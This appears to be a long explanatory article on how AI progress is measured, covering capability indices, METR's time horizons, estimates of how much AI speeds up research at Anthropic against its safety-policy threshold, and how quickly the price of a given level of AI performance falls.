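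Anthropic's speedup also appears in the ordinary ECI. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose from 130 to 146.4, or about 13 points a year. From then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose about 23 points a year, 1.8 times as fast. This is a crude check based on three models. Epoch AI's interval for Sonnet 4.5 runs from 143 to 149, and moving that score from the top of the interval to the bottom changes the ratio from 1.3 to 2.7. But the check supports METR's finding with benchmarks that Anthropic did not choose.

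So the AP's statement that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly is defensible, but the broader claim that "AI progress has doubled" is not. A company that was behind can double its rate of improvement without the industry's best score rising any faster, at least until it takes the lead. The next section discusses how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI doing research.

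### Does AI capability have a good y-axis?

All of these ratios are valid only if equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability. Some critics argue that no available measure has this property, so nobody can say whether capability itself is growing steadily, exponentially or even faster.

A score measures how well a model answers certain questions, which is a rough guide to how capable the model is. As with the two students' exam marks earlier, scores can put models in the right order of capability, but the relative sizes of the gaps between scores may not match those of the gaps in capability.

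The distances between models on the ECI depend on the curve its designers assumed. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark. With the σ curve, each model is one unit above the last, so progress is steady. If capability were proportional to the score, the second gain would be about two thirds of the first, and progress would have slowed. With a curve that approaches 0% and 100% more gradually, such as the Cauchy distribution's, the second gain is 1.9 times the first. The same scores can therefore produce a slowdown, a steady trend or an acceleration as large as METR's, depending only on the assumed curve.

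A real index is less fragile than this example. It combines benchmarks of many difficulties, so most good models score near the middle of at least one, where the choice of curve matters less. A different curve would therefore change the gaps between neighbouring models much more than the trend over several years. But the disputes about Mythos and about Anthropic's last twelve months concern short periods, where the choice of curve matters more.

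Part of the acceleration of 2024 might also come from a change in the tests. Designers try to make new benchmarks hard enough to separate the latest models, and in Epoch AI's data, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. Many of the new benchmarks also test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The fit is supposed to separate improvements in models from differences between benchmarks, but it can do so only if every benchmark follows the same curve, which is doubtful. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2 is consistent with a change in the tests, but it is equally consistent with Epoch AI's explanation.

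This objection is weaker against the Anthropic result. If the whole scale had stretched in late 2025, OpenAI's line should have bent along with Anthropic's, since the ECI scores both companies' models on the same scale. According to nostalgebraist, it did not. A shift towards programming benchmarks, where Claude models do unusually well, could still favour Anthropic. But Anthropic has also moved up in the ranking, which doesn't depend on the distances between scores. Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was level with or slightly ahead of its best rival the following June.

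### A straight line and an exponential

The ECI chart and METR's time horizon chart show largely the same trend on different scales. The best models' ECI scores rise along a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizon curves steeply upwards on an ordinary axis, so progress looks steady on the first chart and explosive on the second.

The formulas already suggest this. METR's success curve from the previous section can be written as

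p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where h is the model's time horizon and t is the length of the task. This is the ECI formula with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. If capability on the ECI corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line in one must be an exponential in the other.

Whether they do correspond is a matter for data, because the ECI doesn't use task lengths. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. They obtained

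horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. One unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, and their trend of 0.55 units a year multiplies it by 7.6, a doubling about every four months. The correspondence has held up since. The best public ECI score rose about 15 points in the year to mid-2026, which at 5 points per doubling is three doublings of the horizon. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months gives 3.3. The two measures therefore agree about recent progress, although they share a heavy emphasis on programming and may share its distortions.

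Their agreement does not show which scale is closer to capability. If capability were proportional to the horizon in hours, the update from Claude Opus 4.5, with about 5 hours, to Claude Opus 4.6, with about 12, would add 7 hours, more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, which seems far more plausible.

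Another possible explanation for the exponential is that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Steady improvement in AI would then produce exponentially growing horizons. For example, a mathematician might solve in an hour a problem that would take a beginner months of study, yet few people would call the mathematician a thousand times as capable.

The counterargument is that employers pay for time, so someone who wants to know how much paid work AI could take over may have good reason to count hours, provided that models can do the work reliably. But then "AI capability is growing exponentially" means that task length is growing exponentially, and a reader who prefers the ECI can describe the same models as improving at a constant rate. Until someone finds a reason to prefer one scale, whether progress is called accelerating or steady depends on which scale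 is used.

### Years of past progress

METR also expressed its result as roughly two years of past progress in one year. This is easier to understand than 29 index points, doesn't depend on the index's zero or unit, and is harder to misread as "twice as capable".

Time works best as a unit when a later model catches up with an earlier one. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 on the ECI in November 2025. The best models had passed that level in April, when OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, so Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind. Stretching the scale would not change the seven-month gap, because the comparison uses only the order of the scores. Both scores do, however, have error margins of a few points.

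Time is a less reliable unit at the frontier because no earlier model covered the range that Anthropic's models covered in the last year. METR had to assume that the old trend would have continued. "Two years of progress" means the time the old trend would have needed to gain the same number of points, so the figure also depends on the assumption that those points are equal.

On the ECI, the industry progressed almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so two years of progress at the later pace equal almost four at the earlier one. A claim that progress doubled should therefore state its baseline. METR's is Anthropic's average pace over the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025, though even Cotra, who works at METR, gives it as the previous twelve months.

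## How much faster AI makes AI research

In 2026 Anthropic and METR published four easily confused multiples about research at Anthropic. Engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Research staff estimated in March that AI gave them 4 times their normal output, and by October the figure from staff polls was about 12. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

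| Multiple | What it compares | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 8x | Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 against 2024 | Company code records |
| 4x | A person's output with AI against the same person's output without it, March 2026 | Poll of 130 research staff |
| 12x | Speed at one's own work with the best internal model, October 2026 | Informal Slack polls |
| 2x | Capability gained per year, since October 2025 against the 19 months before | METR's analysis of the AECI and unpublished data |

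### Code output and labour uplift

The code figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is the number of lines merged per engineer per day, where "merged" means added to the company's shared codebase. It stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and started to climb in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's time-horizon study, puts it at 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

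Anthropic's article gives two baselines for the 8x figure, 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. They can't both be exact, because output had already risen in 2025. The baseline for METR's 2x figure also extends into late 2025, and code output has grown only about threefold since then.

Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The gain is also limited by human review, which had become a new bottleneck by May 2026, when Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code.

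The 4x comes from a poll in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. This is a labour uplift, which compares a worker's output with AI to what the same worker would produce now without it, not to what they produced in 2024. The evidence for the 12x is weaker. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and that METR treated the average as very loose evidence.

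Even "4 times as productive" has several meanings, including time saved and value produced. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes were worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's best work.

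Ryan Greenblatt separates these meanings in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026). Greenblatt prefers to measure "serial labor acceleration", the factor by which all employees would have to speed up, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to do as well without AI as it now does with it. Quadrupling the staff would help less than quadrupling everyone's speed, because a larger staff needs more coordination. The conversions below all use labour uplift in this serial sense.

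### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic, started from the doubling in progress and worked backwards to the researchers. Anthropic's models improve because the company uses more training compute and because it finds better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to supply the whole speed-up:

S = (1 − w) + w · v

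S is the progress speed-up, w is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithmic efficiency, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, and v is the factor by which efficiency gains have sped up. For S to be 2, v has to be 1 + 1/w, which is 2.5 if efficiency supplied two thirds of earlier progress and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra got the same range, then widened it to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

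Efficiency gains in turn need researchers and chips for their experiments. Cotra combined the two in a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use for output that depends on several inputs:

v = U^a · K^(1 − a)

Here U is the labour uplift and K is experiment compute as a multiple of what the old trend would have provided. The weight a measures how much labour matters compared with compute. Cotra gave them equal weight (a = ½) and left compute on its old trend (K = 1), so U = v². Efficiency gains that come 2 to 3 times as fast therefore require a labour uplift of 4x to 9x.

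The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, Anthropic offset this difficulty by hiring people and buying chips. At the new pace, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of humans grows about as it did before. If each gain now takes D times as much research as it would have on the old schedule, then

U = (v · D)^(1/a)

With v at 2.5 and no extra difficulty, U is 6.25. U rises to 10, Cotra's final figure, with a D of only 1.26, and to 14 with a D of 1.5. Cotra describes a 10x uplift as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passed outside, and calls the number very uncertain.

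Most of the uncertainty comes from the exponent 1/a. The next table varies the assumptions for a doubling of overall progress. In every case, experiment compute stays on trend and ideas don't get harder to find.

| Share of past progress from efficiency | Weight of labour | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 9x |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 6.3x |
| 2/3 | 0.55 | 5.3x |
| 2/3 | 0.7 | 3.7x |
| 2/3 | 0.3 | 21x |

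The chain also magnifies errors in its starting point. METR would not have been surprised by a progress speed-up of 1.3x or 3x. With a two-thirds share and equal weights, those figures correspond to labour uplifts of 2.1x and 16x. If Anthropic had 1.5 times as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, the 6.3x in the table would fall to 4.2x.

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula with a constant σ for how easily one can replace the other. With equal weights and K = 1, it becomes

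v = (½ + ½ · U^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0.5, v can never exceed 2, even with unlimited labour, so AI could not have made efficiency gains 2.5 times as fast by speeding up researchers alone. Many researchers would have found such a limit plausible. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said experiments were already waiting for chips. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, the constraint is looser than they thought. At 1.3x, v is only 1.45, which is still consistent with a tight constraint.

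### From four times the labour to 1.75 times the progress

Seven months earlier, Greenblatt had used nearly the same formulas in the opposite direction, from labour uplift to overall progress, when Anthropic reported the 4x poll in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Mythos Preview. Greenblatt set the weight of labour at 0.55 and the share of efficiency at two thirds. A 4x labour uplift then makes algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55) and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which Greenblatt also considered somewhat plausible, give overall speedups of 1.3x and 2.1x.

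Greenblatt didn't believe the 4x figure. A true serial uplift of that size would have cut Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until an automated coder from 4 years to 1.3. Greenblatt's own guess for the uplift was 1.55x, which the formula converts to a 1.2x speed-up in progress. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x range Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

Anthropic converted uplift to progress very differently. It wrote in the system card that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. If the observed uplift was 4x, the required uplift would be 40x, which Greenblatt's formula would convert to a progress speed-up of more than 5x. The formula would give Anthropic's answer only if the weight of labour were about 0.25. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its model, or to say so if the poll had captured little more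 than a general impression.

By October the poll results had risen threefold rather than tenfold, and METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's April conversion therefore looks far too cautious, unless most of the speed-up had other causes.

Cotra takes the 12x from the October polls as a surprisingly good match for the 10x from the chain, but the match is weak evidence because the chain could have matched a poll result of 4x or 20x almost as well. If staff overstated their uplift in October by the same ratio that Greenblatt suspected in spring, the true figure would be about 4.7x, and Greenblatt's formula, which ignores the growing difficulty of ideas, would give 1.9x progress. METR's estimate is compatible with either reading of the polls.

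### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the labour

Kwa tried to avoid opinions altogether by starting from the amount of code. The argument treats a researcher's output as another Cobb-Douglas function, with coding and everything else as its inputs. If code output rises by a factor M and the other work stays the same,

U = M^β

where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, the labour uplift is √8, or about 2.8x. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable. A share of 30% would give 1.9x and a share of 70% would give 4.3x.

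The result depends little on whether coding can replace other work. If it can't easily do so, researchers would have little use for extra code, and they would write 8 times as much only if AI had made coding perhaps 23 times as fast per hour. That would free most of their coding time for other things. If coding can replace other work, they would shift almost all their time to it, and a fivefold gain per hour would be enough to explain the 8x. Kwa gets an uplift between 2.75x and 2.91x across this range, or between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

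These calculations count every new line of code as equal to an old one, which is doubtful. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing the 8x by 1.83, the middle of that range, gives 4.4x and lowers the uplift to about 2x. People also write code that they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. A commenter on Kwa's note adds that a team can test more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

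On the other hand, the formula assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. A 1.3x gain in non-coding work would raise the estimate from 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x and acknowledges that others at METR disagree.

One comparison in the note mixes the speed of algorithmic research with the overall progress of models. Using Greenblatt's weight, Kwa calculates that the 2.8x labour uplift makes algorithmic research 1.77 times as fast with compute held fixed. Kwa compares this with Anthropic's safety threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. On that basis, reaching the threshold would take an uplift of about 3.5x. But the threshold concerns the models' overall progress, part of which comes from training compute. Greenblatt's second step converts the 1.77x into a 1.5x speedup in overall progress and raises the necessary uplift to 5.3x.

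### Why self-reports are weak evidence

METR has the best-known evidence that developers misjudge how much AI helps them. Between February and June 2025, it ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks in their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

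The result is out of date as a measure of AI tools, and METR started a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reported on it in February, with data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The central estimates are equivalent to working 1.22x and 1.04x as fast.

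METR considers these numbers unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which are the tasks where AI is likely to save the most time. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers also ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

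Neither trial shows that the 4x figure from Anthropic was wrong, since Anthropic's researchers had better models, more practice and different work. But the first trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The second shows how hard it has become to check their estimates, and this will get harder because fewer people will agree to be in the comparison group as AI becomes more useful.

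In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, criticized the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but wrote that the report did not adequately support it. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

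### Anthropic's threshold

Such an acceleration is one of the conditions under which Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions. In March 2025 Anthropic described the condition as an ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The current wording, in effect since July 8, 2026, concerns the pace of capability progress (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Zinner quotes its main terms in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

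A doubling means "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace. Anthropic says this "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. It compares its pace both with what it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such a contribution. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects all of this. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet it.

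If the threshold were measured in labour uplift, we would already be well past it. Staff reported 4x in March, and even Kwa's more cautious estimate, based on code, is above 2x. On Greenblatt's numbers, a 2x labour uplift makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. A threshold on code output would have been crossed in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

The 2x also depends on the baseline. METR's baseline is an average over 19 months, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. That progress could be faster than METR's average, in which case the 2x is too high for the policy's purpose. But if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, METR's baseline includes part of its effect, and the 2x is too low.

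### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applied the new threshold for the first time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) highlighted the signs of faster automated research. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR could read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators (measures that should move before benchmark scores do) implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

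METR was right about that. The public wording was true, but it would have been equally true of an acceleration of 1.2x. A difference of 0.03 is far too small to measure when reasonable analyses of the capability index alone range from 1.1x to 2.9x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

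Whether AI caused the acceleration is a separate question. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Bot Mutiny notes that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

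The 80% is a share of the increase in the pace of progress, not of all progress. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would have been 1.2. At METR's central figures, a threshold that required AI alone to double the old pace would therefore not yet have been met. Anthropic's wording requires only that automation be a substantial part of the cause, so 80% is more than enough.

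### The November statement

Anthropic's position changed over about two weeks in the documents for its stock market listing. In the first version of its prospectus, from October 26, the company warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended version of November 2, it added that this had already occurred in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models.

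The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the other statement is about the company's expected pace. On November 6, Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic's observed progress put it past the threshold.

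A good reason to count expectations is that benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will recognize an acceleration late. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than the slope of a benchmark trend. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

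## Epoch's finding that the price of AI performance falls 13-fold a year

The speed-up at Anthropic concerns the best models a company can build. In September 2026, Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI looked at how quickly an existing level of performance gets cheaper, and found that its price falls 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. News coverage often shortened this finding. For example, the headline of *The price of AI is crashing* (Martindale, 2026), on the website Tom's Hardware, compares "the price of AI" with Moore's law. That phrase could refer to several prices, some of which are rising.

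### The cheapest way to reach a score

Roodman and Emberson used five benchmarks covering mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score at different dates, comparing models, reasoning settings (how long a model reasons before it answers) and token limits. They measured price in dollars per question, which accounts for the number of tokens a model uses.

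Suppose one model scores 80% at 30 cents a question, a second scores 76% at 5 cents, and a third scores 60% at 1 cent. The price of a 75% score is 5 cents a question. It falls when someone finds a way to score at least 75% for less. A new model that scores higher but costs 40 cents a question doesn't change it.

The best-known example comes from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. According to Roodman and Bye, a model in OpenAI's o3 series, released on January 31, 2025, could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. At the average rate they report, 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

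Prices fell by 50% to 52% a quarter on the mathematics benchmarks (16x to 19x a year) and by 39% to 43% on the game-based puzzles (7x to 10x a year). TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes, however, that the price on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. An annual rate for that benchmark would depend mostly on whether the period measured included the drop.

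The age of a performance level matters even more than the subject. When models first reach a level, its price falls 66% a quarter, or 75x a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7x a year. Roodman and Bye call the later decline half as fast, which is true of the percentages, but it is little more than a third as fast on the logarithmic scale they use to compare technologies. The 13-fold figure therefore probably understates how much the price of today's best performance will fall in the first year, and greatly overstates the yearly fall for a capability that is already two years old.

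Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors reach it and technology improves. If so, part of the early drop in price comes from shrinking profit margins.

The detailed measurements cover only the three years since 2023. Coarser evidence suggests that the same rate goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3, and Roodman and Bye's summary gives 13-fold a year for "the past five years". At that rate, extending the period from three years to five raises the implied total fall from about 2,200-fold to about 370,000-fold.

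### Tokens, questions and the newest model

Roodman and Bye illustrate the rate with a new car whose sticker price falls from $50,000 to $296 in two years. The arithmetic is right, since 13 squared is 169, but the analogy uses the wrong price. A sticker price is for a particular car, so its nearest equivalent in AI is a model's list price per token. Zhu found that such prices fall 7% a year, and at that rate the car would still cost about $43,500 after two years. The 13-fold fall is more like a fall in the price of the cheapest vehicle from any maker that can match the old car's lap time.

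The 40% yearly fall that Zhu found at constant capability was uneven. February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, account for half of the total change. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall, though its uncertainty range allows for a modest fall or rise.

Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a capability threshold, which is closer to Roodman and Emberson's method. That price fell 1.6x a year at one threshold and 2.3x at a higher one. Part of the gap between these rates and 13x may come from token use. If a newer model reaches the same score with a fifth of the tokens, the price per question falls fivefold even if the price per token stays the same. But Zhu's thresholds and period also differ from Epoch AI's, so dividing one rate by the other would not reliably estimate the saving in tokens.

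In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has instead risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models have become larger and reason for longer. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes 100 times as many tokens, that result costs ten times as much as the previous best. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

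Higher spending therefore explains some of the progress in benchmark scores. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, holding the cost of running the test constant roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond. The effect was smaller on mathematics and programming.

The philosopher Toby Ord stresses that a company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replied that this expense may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. Both points can hold, since a customer satisfied with last year's performance soon pays much less, while one who always wants the best model keeps paying for longer reasoning.

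### The provider's cost and the customer's bill

A provider's cost is what it spends on chips, electricity and staff to answer a question. Outsiders usually see only the price it charges. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) concludes from falling prices that frontier models are becoming "cheaper to run at any given level of performance". That is probably true, but Epoch AI's data show only that customers can buy the same performance for less.

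A developer's total spending also doesn't show how much an answer costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023. That spending has since multiplied, but it includes research and training, and the number of answers has also grown.

Hardware needs give a rough idea of how much the cost varies between models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 60 million AI agents at once with Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent using Claude Fable 5, the stronger model, would therefore need roughly 30 to 60 times as much hardware.

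The customer's bill depends on usage as well as price:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Suppose an office gives a model 10,000 tasks a month, each using 2,000 tokens, at $10 per million tokens. It pays $200 a month. A year later, the price per token has halved, but the office now uses a model that reasons for longer and takes 20,000 tokens per task. Its monthly bill has risen fivefold, to $1,000.

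The same thing can happen when a customer switches to a model with a lower list price. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the actual costs of running eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. The table compares two of them. Thinking tokens are the tokens a model produces while reasoning before it answers.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
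| Thinking tokens used | 34.1 million | 208.7 million |
| Cost of thinking tokens | $477 | $626 |
| Total cost of all nine sets | $527 | $643 |

Gemini 3 Flash cost 79% less per output token than GPT-5.2 but used six times as many thinking tokens, so the whole job cost 22% more. The gap varied greatly by task. Gemini 3 Flash cost about six times as much on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, and about a quarter as much on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

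Across all pairs of models and sets of tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons (22%). When Chen and colleagues removed the cost of thinking tokens, the number of these reversals fell by 70%. Their comparison does not hold the score constant, so a model that cost more may also have given better answers. List prices would also be hard to correct in advance, because the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 between repeated runs of the same question.

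Agents add to the bill because they read files, run programs and try again after errors. The cloud-services company DoiT cites a preprint by Bai and colleagues, who studied eight frontier models on real programming problems. Agent tasks used up to 1,000 times as many tokens as discussing or reasoning about code, and the total varied up to 30-fold between runs. A company that moves its programmers from chat to agents could therefore pay more even after several years of falling token prices.

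Lower prices also encourage people to use more AI. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* calls this the Jevons paradox, after the observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase total spending on it. A fall in the price of AI therefore does not predict a fall in spending on AI, though customers who spend more may also get far more work done.

| Quantity | Change per year | Source |
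|---|---|---|
| List price per token of the same model | down 7% | Zhu |
| List price per token at constant capability | down 40% | Zhu |
| Lowest price per question at a fixed score | down 13-fold | Roodman |
| Cost of a benchmark run with the best model | up 3x to 18x | *The Price of Progress* |
| Anthropic's total spending on compute | up 4x | Epoch AI |

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

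The price of a given level of performance can fall because chips get cheaper, sellers accept lower margins, or models need less computing for the same answer. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes using token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark.

They first estimated how fast the price of a given score fell among models on the price-performance frontier, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. They then repeated this for open-weight models only. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If the price falls faster for the full group than for open-weight models, lower margins are a likely reason. Finally, they divided the open-weight rate by the improvement in hardware and attributed what remained to algorithms.

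Applied to the published rates, the method gives these factors, which multiply to the total apart from rounding:

| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 1.15x | 1.43x | 3.2x |
| Mathematics (mock AIME) | 11.7x | 2.5x | 1.43x | 3.3x |

The algorithmic factor is nearly the same on both benchmarks. The competition factor explains almost all of the difference in the total. It accounts for 9% of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond and 37% on mathematics, measured on a logarithmic scale. This split is very uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval runs from 2.4x to 11.5x for all frontier models and from 2.2x to 9.6x for the open-weight ones, so the data are consistent with competition having no effect.

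The hardware factor assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, or 1.43x. The title of the source the paper cites instead describes a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar, or 1.3x. Using 1.3x would raise the algorithmic share on GPQA Diamond to about 3.5x, and using the 1.49x that Epoch AI now estimates would lower it to 3.1x, so the choice matters little here. "Algorithms" covers all gains not attributed to hardware, including those from better training data and distillation, and it applies to running a model rather than training one.

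On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, the price fell an estimated 4.7x a year. That estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval runs from 0.7x to 32x, so the price may have risen. The rate also depended strongly on performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31x a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7x for the lowest, which fits Epoch AI's finding that the newest levels of performance get cheaper fastest.

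### Earlier estimates

Estimates of a roughly tenfold annual fall are older than Epoch AI's report. In November 2024 Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm a16z calculated that the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had fallen 1,000-fold in three years. For a higher score that GPT-4 was the first to reach, he found a 62-fold fall since March 2023, or about 12-fold a year. He warned that developers could have trained their models on the exam, which would make the fall look faster than it was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also put the fall at tenfold a year.

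Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 popularized another figure. Silicon Canals reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5's performance on MMLU fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop "in about 18 months". Those dates are 23 months apart, which makes the drop about 19x a year. Over 18 months it would be about 43x a year, more than twice the correct rate.

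In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given level of performance had fallen between 9x and 900x a year across six benchmarks. For GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions, it had fallen 40x a year. The fastest falls were all recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. One would expect very high rates for levels that models had only just reached, since the price of a new level falls fastest.

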